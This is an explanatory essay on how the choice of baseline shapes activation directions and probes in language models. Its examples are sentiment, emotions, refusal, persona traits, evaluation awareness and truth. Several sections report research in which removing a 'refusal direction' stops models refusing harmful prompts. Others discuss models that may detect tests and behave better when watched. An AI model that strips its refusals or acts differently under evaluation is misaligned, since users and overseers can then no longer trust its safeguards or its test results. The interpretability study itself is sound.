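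Many concepts in language models have a natural opposite. To find a direction for positive sentiment, a researcher could use either negative or neutral sentences as controls. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with three sentences: "This film is wonderful", "This film is awful" and "This film lasts two hours".

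Write μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ for the average activations on positive, negative and neutral sentences. Each of the two poles, positive and negative, has its own target-minus-neutral vector:

u₊ = μ₊ − μ₀

u₋ = μ₋ − μ₀

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

u₊ − u₋ = μ₊ − μ₋

The right-hand side is the vector we get by using the opposite pole as the baseline. It equals the difference between the two target-minus-neutral vectors, so anything they share cancels. For example, positive and negative reviews both express an opinion. If expressing an opinion shifts the activations equally in both cases, that shift disappears from the opposite-pole vector but remains in u₊.

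The neutral average also cancels, so the choice of neutral text doesn't affect the opposite-pole vector. Brain researchers rely on the same fact. *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs* used a somewhat arbitrary memory condition as its baseline and then compared the other conditions directly with each other. It repeated the analysis with a different baseline and got the same results, as the algebra predicts.

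In a toy example, an activation has only two numbers, one for how opinionated the text is and one for how positive it is. "The wonderful film" gives (3, 2), "the awful film" gives (3, −2) and "the running time" gives (0, 0). Subtracting the awful film's activation from the wonderful film's gives the opposite-pole vector, (0, 4), while subtracting the running time's gives the positive-minus-neutral vector, (3, 2). A sentence's score on either vector is the first number of its activation times the first number of the vector, plus the second times the second.

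| Sentence | Activation | Score with opposite-pole baseline | Score with neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is wonderful | (3, 2) | 8 | 13 |
| The film is half wonderful, half awful | (3, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| The film lasts two hours | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The film is awful | (3, −2) | −8 | 5 |

With the neutral baseline, the "positive sentiment" detector scores a harsh review higher than a factual statement. The opposite-pole baseline fixes the ranking of reviews, but the detector then can't distinguish a mixed review from text that contains no review. The neutral baseline is therefore better for detecting whether a text expresses an opinion, and the opposite-pole baseline is better for identifying whether that opinion is positive or negative.

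Steering experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, show that the opposite-pole vector is one-sided. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave the model positive and negative prompts and measured how often the steered reply expressed the prompt's sentiment more strongly than the unsteered reply.

| Vector added | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
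| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Both poles minus neutral | not reported | not reported | 0.56 |

Adding the positive-minus-negative vector strengthened the sentiment in most replies to positive prompts and weakened it in most replies to negative ones. The reversed vector did the opposite. To push the model toward expressing sentiment of either kind, the researchers averaged the examples from both poles and subtracted the average over neutral sentences. In the notation above, that vector is (u₊ + u₋)/2, the part that the opposite-pole vector cancels. Its score of 0.56 is only slightly above chance. That score comes from 500 prompts, and the researchers don't state whether the other two rows used the same ones, so the overall scores are only roughly comparable. The large gap between positive and negative prompts doesn't depend on that comparison.

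In the later paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the two baselines more directly, using five models and three concepts (sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression). They added vectors of equal length to the activations and measured the effect with a classifier trained to tell the two poles apart. The opposite-pole vector raised the target pole's score and lowered the opposite pole's score by 0.294 each. The target-minus-neutral vector moved the scores in the same directions, but by only 0.055 each. Less than a fifth as much of its effect was along the line between the poles, and the rest went toward other differences between target and neutral text.

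When the comparison text is neutral, the vector also captures other differences between the two sets, which depend on the neutral text the researcher chooses. If the positive examples are film reviews and the neutral ones are random sentences, the vector will represent film as well as sentiment. In part of the later work, the researchers wrote neutral sentences on the same topics as the opinionated ones, which removes most of this problem.

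The terms "unipolar" and "bipolar" switch meaning between the two papers, so it helps to check the formulas when reading both. The positive-minus-negative vector is "unipolar" in the steering paper, because it favors one pole, and "bipolar" in the geometry paper, because it compares two.

### The average of all other concepts

Many concepts have no obvious opposite, and researchers often want directions for dozens of them at once. They can then use all the other concepts as the baseline for each one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) did this for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

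*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeats the procedure on a Gemma model, using stories about 171 emotions. It averages the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. It then averages over the stories for each emotion and subtracts the average over all 171 emotions.

The original method also uses neutral text as a second baseline, because the raw vectors responded to things unrelated to emotion as well. The researchers run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the main directions in which its activations vary, and remove enough of these directions from every emotion vector to account for half of the variation. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't publish their neutral transcripts, so the replication had to use a reconstruction, and differences between the transcripts could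 make the resulting vectors differ.

Comparing a concept with the average of other concepts cancels what they have in common, as comparing it with its opposite does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust) with the average of the other seven. The eight resulting vectors add up to zero before rescaling, so the eight scores for any text do too. No text can therefore score high on all eight, and a passage that expresses every emotion equally could get the same scores as a weather report.

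The result also depends on which concepts are on the list. If the list contains only unpleasant emotions, their shared unpleasantness cancels, and the anger vector captures what distinguishes anger from emotions like sadness and fear. Adding joy, love and gratitude to the list brings some of the unpleasantness back into the anger vector, even though the stories about anger are the same. Researchers therefore need to report the whole list along with any direction computed from it.

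### Minimal pairs

The closest match is a minimal pair, two texts that differ by a word or two. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes topic, length, style and nearly everything else, leaving the concept together with the words that changed.

Suppose a character has broken a vase, and the researcher compares "I didn't break it" with "I broke it". The statements differ in honesty but also in negation, and the researcher can remove this confound with a crossed design.

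A pair can also match too closely. If the control is "I don't remember who broke it", the character may be lying in both versions, and most of the deception will cancel out. An experimenter who sees a small difference could then conclude that the model barely represents deception. Minimal pairs are best for testing one rival explanation.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

The choice of baseline matters in practice when researchers study how models handle harmful requests. A developer may want to know whether a model recognizes that a request is harmful, separately from whether it refuses, because a model that recognizes the harm and helps anyway needs a different fix from one that doesn't notice it.

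In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions, using activations at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. As *HARC* (2026) recounts, removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers named it the refusal direction after that effect.

The prompts, however, differ in harmfulness. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method, computing its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. A model trained for safety refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal vary together and the contrast can't separate them.

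Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for the cases they were studying.

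At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the instruction, they were closer to those for other requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused also switched from grouping by harmfulness to grouping by refusal. The researchers concluded that activations reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal a few tokens later. In a presentation of the work, Zhao and colleagues reported that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

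Steering a harmless request along either direction could make the model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions represented different things. The team designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They described a user's request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

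| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | "No" |

The cake rows show that the harmfulness direction can change the model's answer about harm. The last row is the most informative about the refusal direction, because if adding that direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer about the bomb should have stayed "Certainly".

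A reader commenting on *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the research, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model more likely to produce words of refusal. That seems right. The test is good evidence that the refusal direction isn't a harmfulness direction, but "refusal" may be too strong a name for a direction that makes words like "No" and "Sorry" more likely.

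Zhao and colleagues found the difference by changing the token they read activations from as well as by regrouping the prompts. Where a researcher reads the activations is therefore part of the comparison, even when the contrast set stays the same. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared two directions computed from the same prompts at the same layer. One came from the final token of the prompt, and the other from the largest value that each unit reached across all the tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity. Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. Good separation therefore doesn't establish that two researchers have found the same direction.

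Llorente-Saguer also tested models from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Harmful prompts remained about as easy to detect, with AUROC changing by no more than 0.003. This fits the view that models recognize harm separately from refusing. The prompts needed cleaning first because nearly all the harmful ones ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't, so a detector using only punctuation could have separated them almost perfectly.

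Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, kept the control prompts fixed and varied the targets. The controls were harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. One set of targets contained harmful requests that it refused, and the other contained harmless requests that it refused by mistake, such as a request to translate into French a question about making chlorine gas. The two resulting directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so a developer who removed it to fix the mistaken refusals would also lose many of the correct ones.

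Both directions use the same controls, so subtracting one from the other cancels them, as in the sentiment algebra. This leaves the difference between harmful and harmless requests when the model refuses both. The result isn't purely a direction for harmfulness with refusal held constant, because the requests also came from different datasets and differed in vocabulary. Maskey and colleagues warn that a probe could separate the two kinds of refusal from the first layer, probably because of such surface differences.

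Refusals also differ from one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that directions from different kinds of refusal fall into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't carry out or that lack necessary details. Steering with directions from the safety cluster raised refusal rates at lower strengths. Researchers who compare refused with answered prompts therefore have to choose which refusals to include, because a set of mostly impossible requests will give a different direction from a set of mostly dangerous ones.

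To study how a model recognizes harm, a researcher could compare harmful and harmless requests, all of which the model answered. To study refusal, it is better to compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Neither comparison is perfectly matched. For example, the harmful requests that a model answers may be milder or more cleverly disguised than the ones it refuses, and the result would then partly reflect that difference.

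### The baseline in Anthropic's persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy or humor. Other researchers have reused the method often enough that its baseline is well documented.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the method to 240 traits. For each one, a researcher starts with a description, and a strong language model then writes five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts.

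*Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait, chosen to bring the trait out. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for showing the intended trait, or its opposite, and the researchers keep only answers that score at least 50 on both. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then subtract the average for prompts that suppress the trait from the average for prompts that encourage it.

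Both sides use the same questions, and each has a system prompt that describes a character, so the effects of topic and of having such a prompt largely cancel. The grading step keeps answers in which the model ignored the instruction out of the target set.

The baseline, however, is another character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to models that haven't yet learned to chat, gives an example for evil. In the target prompt, a man called Alex "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm". In the control prompt, Alex has a strong ethical compass and devotes every action to human wellbeing. By the earlier algebra, the resulting vector is the difference between evil and ordinary minus the difference between saintly and ordinary. A higher score could therefore mean that the model has become more malicious or that it has become less saintly.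 To tell these apart, a researcher would need a third set of answers, given with no instruction about character.

The kind of baseline may also vary unintentionally between traits. The suppressing prompt for evil describes an actively good person, but one for humor might just ask for a plain, serious answer, which would be close to neutral text. The humor vector would then resemble a target-minus-neutral vector while the evil vector was an opposite-pole one, so comparing their lengths or scores would be misleading.

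*PERSONA* (2026) tested whether it matters which language model writes the prompts, and found that the vectors still worked well when smaller open models wrote them. This suggests that the vectors don't depend heavily on the prompts' wording, but it doesn't test the choice of baseline, since every model wrote prompts to bring out a trait and prompts to suppress it. A researcher could test that choice by keeping the encouraging prompts, replacing the suppressing ones with ordinary instructions, and measuring how much the vector's direction changes.

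### Matching the baseline to the question

You can use the same target prompts for several of these comparisons, and collecting a second or third control set usually takes little work. The table lists the main options for a language model.

| Baseline | What it cancels | What it leaves | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or random text (the nearest thing to rest) | Nothing, or only what all text shares | The concept plus topic, style and task | As a common reference point, to see which of two conditions rises or falls |
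| Degraded text, such as nonwords | Letters, length and layout | Word meaning, grammar and sentence meaning together | To find units involved in language before making narrower comparisons |
| Opposite pole | Whatever both poles share, including topic and strength of feeling | The difference between the poles | To tell one pole from the other, or to steer toward one |
| Neutral text on the same topics | Topic and format | The target pole, including what it shares with its opposite | To detect whether the concept is present at all |
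| Average of all other concepts | Whatever the listed concepts share | What sets one concept apart from the rest of the list | To compare many concepts that have no clear opposites |
| Closely matched text, such as false-photograph stories or minimal pairs | Nearly everything except the intended difference | The concept, the changed words and any difference in difficulty | To rule out a particular rival explanation |
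| Same kind of request, different response from the model | Most of the content | The response and whatever caused it | To separate what a model recognizes from what it does |

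## Separating the concept from the form of the prompt

Even a sensible baseline can leave a confound, such as a multiple-choice format used in every target prompt but no control prompt. We can use simple algebra to work out how much the format contributes to the direction and how to remove that contribution.

### How much a confound counts

Suppose each attribute of a prompt, such as its topic or format, adds a fixed vector to the activations regardless of the prompt's other attributes. Then

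a(x) = m + Σ zₖ(x) vₖ

where m is the same for every prompt, vₖ is the vector for attribute k, and zₖ(x) is 1 if prompt x has that attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over the target prompts replaces zₖ(x) with tₖ, the share of target prompts that have the attribute. Averaging over the control prompts replaces it with cₖ, the share of control prompts that have it. The difference-of-means direction is therefore

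d = Σ (tₖ − cₖ) vₖ

The weight on each attribute is the share of target prompts that have it minus the share of control prompts that do. The concept has a weight of 1, because all the targets have it and none of the controls do. A format that appears in every target and no control also has a weight of 1. If 80% of the targets and 30% of the controls have the format, its weight is 0.5. If half of each have it, its weight is 0.

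Two attributes with equal weights can still differ in influence, because one attribute's vector may be longer than the other's. Suppose the format's vector is three times as long as the concept's and perpendicular to it. With a weight of 1 on each, the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the format and 0.32 with the concept, so a researcher who named it after the concept would be naming it after its smaller component.

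A crossed design varies the two properties independently, so that each appears equally often with and without the other. Take a researcher who wants the direction for "this is a test". Write E for the vector that a test adds and F for the vector that benchmark format adds. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions.) The four average activations are then:

| | Benchmark format | Casual wording |
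|---|---|---|
| Test | m + E + F | m + E |
| Real use | m + F | m |

The easy comparison, between benchmark questions (top left) and casual chats (bottom right), gives E + F. Subtracting the average of the bottom row from the average of the top row gives E alone. Subtracting the right column's average from the left column's gives F, the size of the confound.

Linear probes have the same problem for a slightly different reason. When format and concept always occur together, a probe can classify every training prompt correctly using the format, the concept, or any mixture of the two, so nothing in training favors the concept. On crossed prompts, a probe that used only the format would be right half the time.

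Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. Sycophancy and the five rival explanations listed earlier would need 64, and some of those can't exist, since a reply can't both correct a false belief and endorse it. If the attributes' vectors add, the researcher doesn't need every cell, as long as each rival attribute is equally common on both sides of the contrast. Where that is impractical, least-squares regression can estimate each vector from uneven sets, provided no rival attribute or combination of them perfectly predicts the concept.

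*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as common sources of irrelevant variation, and warns that hidden imbalances can remain after deliberate balancing. The averaging method may be one source of these imbalances. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) averages over all response tokens, where others average each response first, so longer responses count for more. For example, suppose half the responses on each side are lists and half are prose. If the target lists are 300 tokens long and all other responses are 100, lists supply 75% of the target tokens and 50% of the control tokens. List format then enters the direction with a weight of 0.25, even though the prompts look balanced.

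Matched pairs balance many attributes automatically. According to *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, the difference of means equals the average within-pair difference when every pair counts equally. Pairing therefore doesn't change the result of the calculation, and it helps only to the extent that the two members of each pair match.

### When attributes interact

The algebra assumes that a test adds the same vector to a benchmark question as to a casual one. Brain researchers make the equivalent assumption, called pure insertion, when they subtract brain activity during one task from activity during another. Karl Friston and colleagues rejected this assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996).

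Their experiment crossed object recognition with name retrieval, which brain-imaging researchers call a factorial design. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, which is involved in recognizing objects. But the region's response to recognizing an object changed a great deal when people also retrieved its name.

Some invented numbers show why this is a problem for subtraction. Suppose the region's signal is 0 at baseline, 2 when people recognize an object, 0 when they retrieve a name without seeing an object, and 5 when they do both. Subtracting recognition alone from the combined task gives name retrieval an effect of 3, but subtracting the baseline from name retrieval alone gives 0. Both subtractions are correct, because the effect of name retrieval depends on whether people are also recognizing an object. This dependence is called an interaction, and a researcher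 who made only one of the two comparisons would not detect it.

In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price looked back on the practice of crediting an activation to the added process and called it "our first misconception". They distinguished two ways of building a comparison. A researcher can change the task so that it needs an extra process, or keep the task the same and vary the materials or context along several dimensions. The second way doesn't assume pure insertion, and it lets the researcher test for interactions.

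For a language model, we can add an interaction vector W that appears only when a prompt is both a test and in benchmark format. The top left cell of the table becomes m + E + F + W. The effect of a test is then E in casual wording and E + W in benchmark format, and the crossed comparison gives their average, E + W/2. This average is close to both effects when W is short, but may describe neither well when W is long. If W equaled −2E, for example, the two effects would be opposites and their average would be zero.

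Crossing therefore doesn't guarantee a usable direction, but it lets the researcher check for one by computing the direction separately within each format and comparing the two. If the directions are similar, a single detector for both formats is justified. If they differ, it is better to report both than to publish their average.

### The 2006 dispute over localizers

Ten years later, the argument about factorial designs extended to functional localizers in an exchange in *NeuroImage*. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) described a separate localizer scan as a set of cells removed from an implicit factorial design. They concluded that such scans can be unnecessary and can sometimes bias or unduly restrict the results.

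In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended localizers. They argued that functional regions are in slightly different places in different people, so averaging everyone's brain at the same coordinates blurs a region with its neighbors. Testing a few regions chosen in advance also requires much less statistical correction than testing tens of thousands of voxels. They agreed that a full factorial design is the best way to compare several factors, especially when interactions matter, but objected to using it in place of a separate localizer.

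One objection was that researchers who use the difference between faces and objects to choose voxels can't get an unbiased estimate of that difference from the same data, because the choice favors voxels where noise exaggerated it. The other was that scanner time is limited, so every extra condition leaves fewer measurements for the conditions that matter.

Saxe and colleagues illustrated the localizer approach with Epstein and Kanwisher's study of a region that responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. After locating the region, the experimenters showed furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged without a room. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so spatial layout seemed to be enough to explain the response. This is nearly a 2×2 design, with layout and objects as factors. The missing cell, with neither, would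 be a blank screen. It closely fits the critics' description of removed cells, though the experimenters would probably have learned little from including it.

In a published commentary on the defense, Friston and Henson (2006) recommended putting the localizer inside the factorial design. They answered the objection about bias by saying that nobody would use an effect to guide the search for itself. Researchers would choose voxels by one factor and then test the other factor, or the interaction. In a balanced design, these tests use different combinations of the same measurements. For two independent measurements A and B,

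covariance of (A + B) and (A − B) = variance of A − variance of B

which is zero when A and B are equally noisy. Choosing voxels with a high sum then doesn't favor either sign of the difference.

They also raised a problem that more localizer data can't fix. Using a separate localizer means assuming that a region's selectivity is the same in the localizer and the main experiment. Suppose volunteers watch for repeated pictures while they see faces and objects in the localizer, then do a different task in the main experiment. If the region's preference for faces depends on the task, the researcher can't separate that preference from the effect of the task.

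I think each side was right about a different quantity.

Friston and Henson showed that selecting a region by one factor still allows a fair test of the other factor and the interaction. Saxe and colleagues were right that measuring the size of the selecting effect requires fresh data, and anyone who wants to report how selective a region is needs that measurement. Friston and Henson also suspected that regions defined by localizers would fall out of use within years, but EvLab still uses them.

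Some of the reasons for using localizers are weaker for language models. Researchers can study the identical network, so they don't have to find the same region again in each individual, and extra conditions take little computing time. Most of the work is writing good prompts for every cell. But researchers usually report a unit or feature's selectivity for the same concept they used to choose it, so they still need fresh prompts to measure that selectivity.

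### Prompts that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that notices it is being tested might behave better than it would otherwise. Some have looked for it by training linear probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which is the E + F comparison.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) filled in the other two cells for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic). The chats were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To put real requests into benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual test prompts were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual,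 a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, while the crossed probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual wording | 0.0% | 100.0% |
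| Real use in casual wording | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly, and its results were nearly the same at the other layers. Devbunova also ruled out prompt length and formal tone as explanations. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the raw chats 113, so Devbunova selected chats to match the questions' lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. When chats were rewritten in a formal, academic tone without benchmark structure, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

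This is strong evidence that high accuracy on the usual contrast doesn't establish evaluation awareness, but weaker evidence that the probe tracks format instead. A bare multiple-choice question with four options looks like a test, and a person who received one would probably assume it was. The model may make the same inference, in which case the probe misidentified the prompt's source but correctly detected how the model interpreted it. Devbunova claims only that this kind of probe can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

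The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret. The first line of a MuTual dialogue is a snippet of everyday conversation, which Devbunova calls a proxy for a casual test. Such a line may not suggest a test to the model at all. A probe that classifies all these lines as evaluation has probably learned something else about them, such as the difference between a line of dialogue and a request to a chatbot. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the standard contrast.

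The two probes were also tested differently. The standard probe's training data included no MuTual lines or rewritten chats, whereas the crossed probe was trained on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested on the remaining 20%. The crossed probe could therefore do well by recognizing the four sources. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the real-use prompts in benchmark format and none of the benchmark questions, so traces of its style could distinguish the two. A different cue could distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT, and a linear probe can combine both cues.

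In the one test on unfamiliar sources, neither probe classified a single prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as evaluation. This counts against the idea that the crossed probe had learned a general concept of evaluation, but it isn't decisive, because the model may not represent those requests as tests. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier reported that probes consistently classified safety benchmarks as evaluation, so results of this kind also vary with the training contrast.

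A stronger version of the experiment would use several sources in each cell and keep one of them out of the probe's training data. One model would rewrite the prompts in all four cells, so that differences in style couldn't reveal which cell a prompt came from. The casual tests would also need some sign that they were tests, such as a user who mentions comparing chatbots. Otherwise, the probe would have to detect a fact about the prompt's origin that can't be inferred from the prompt.

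### Matched pairs for evaluation awareness

Stating the context outright avoids that problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 matched pairs of prompts from earlier work. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences within pairs to get a direction for each layer of six models. None of the prompts contain benchmark questions, so the directions can't reflect benchmark format from the training prompts.

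The contrast between "a real user" and "an AI evaluator" could have captured the difference between people and AI systems, because "a real user" suggests a human and "an AI evaluator" is a machine. Adding "a human evaluator" and "an AI user" would complete a 2×2 design and separate the difference between humans and AI systems from the difference between users and evaluators.

The researchers then used the direction to separate real chats from prompts in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, and a control with random directions suggested that this wasn't a general property of the activations. But chats and MASK prompts differ in form as well as purpose, so the test reintroduced the confound that the matched pairs had kept out of training. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that MASK prompts tended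 to score as more like real use than the chats did. Some other difference between the two sets may have determined the scores at those layers.

Steering provides separate evidence. In the four models the researchers steered, pushing activations toward the evaluator side made the models mention being evaluated more often, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, the probe's score for a prompt was a poor predictor of whether the model would mention evaluation, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated zero, which left little variation to predict. The direction seems related to evaluation, but we can't determine from the AUROC figures how much of it is.

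### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers have known about the same problem in truth probes for longer. They give a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and train a probe to separate the true from the false. Such probes can do very well on new topics. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier type of truth probe on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Australia", it failed. They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

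Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They used statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical elements and Spanish vocabulary, along with a negated version of each statement. Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activations is

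a = μ + τG + τsP

where μ is the average for that topic and sentence type. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Because P's contribution depends on the product of truth and negation, it is an interaction in the sense of the 1996 critique.

The equation also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. In those statements, s is always 1, so the difference between true and false lies along G + P. In negated statements it lies along G − P. If we score negated statements on the affirmative direction, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

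2(G − P) · (G + P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²)

When G is longer than P, the direction still works on negated statements, though less well. When they are equally long, the averages are the same, and when P is longer, the direction sorts negated statements backwards.

There is a simpler way to think about P. Consider the four kinds of statement:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
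| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The product τs is 1 exactly when the city is in the named country. P might therefore represent an association between the two names, which the model could compute before it processes the word "not". In affirmative statements, that association is present in every true statement and no false one, so it enters the direction with full weight, just as benchmark format does. Adding negated statements makes the association equally common in true and false statements, so it cancels out.

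One observation by Bürger and colleagues supports this reading. True and false statements comparing numbers, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along G but not along P. Fifty-one and sixty-two aren't associated the way Paris and France are, so a model couldn't use association to tell whether the statement is true. The evidence is indirect, though, and P could still represent something more abstract.

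Whichever reading is right, training on both kinds of sentence helps. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general direction to four sets of 354 statements, two affirmative and two negated, in the larger model Qwen3-32B. The direction separated true from false perfectly within each kind of sentence. Its AUROC on new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, but the median true-positive rate was only 0.50 at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

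Lies that a model writes itself are harder to classify than isolated statements. In the published version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues report 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more realistic ones. Their 2024 preprint had reported 95% on the realistic lies. Detecting an intention to deceive is a different task from detecting a false statement, and it needs its own baselines.

### When truth separates from association

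Later papers disagree about why some truth probes transfer to negated statements and others don't. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to the weaker models rather than to the probes. But they used a lenient standard, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

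They also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes' success depends on what the model learned in training. This control doesn't rule out that the probes detect associations between names, because only a trained model would have learned that Paris goes with France.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

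The relative strength of the two directions fits this pattern. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about 33%. After that, G became dominant and P weakened. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional account as describing a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

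This may also explain part of the difference between models. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where P and G are about equally strong and the formula predicts performance near chance. They read the other models at roughly similar relative depths, so more capable models may complete the change earlier. Repeating the comparison at every layer of every model would show whether weaker models never separate truth from association or do so only later.

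Truth needs to be crossed with the model's knowledge as well as with negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, a single truth direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model can't produce increases. A researcher's labels mark whether a statement is true, but the model may not have learned the fact. Checking which facts the model can produce before building the contrast would keep truth and knowledge separate.

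The difficulty of the statements also matters. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on statements about five cities. Its AUROC was only 0.57, but a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present in a different direction. The five-city statements were also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out length as a partial cause.

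Instructions changed the direction too. When the prompt first asked "Is the following correct?", the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a period, to match the bare statements, gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. But instructions also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic worked poorly on simple facts presented as bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts included an instruction to assess them. A training set meant to find one truth direction for both situations should therefore include bare statements and questions about them, in every combination of true or false and affirmative or negated.

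## How many wordings a contrast needs

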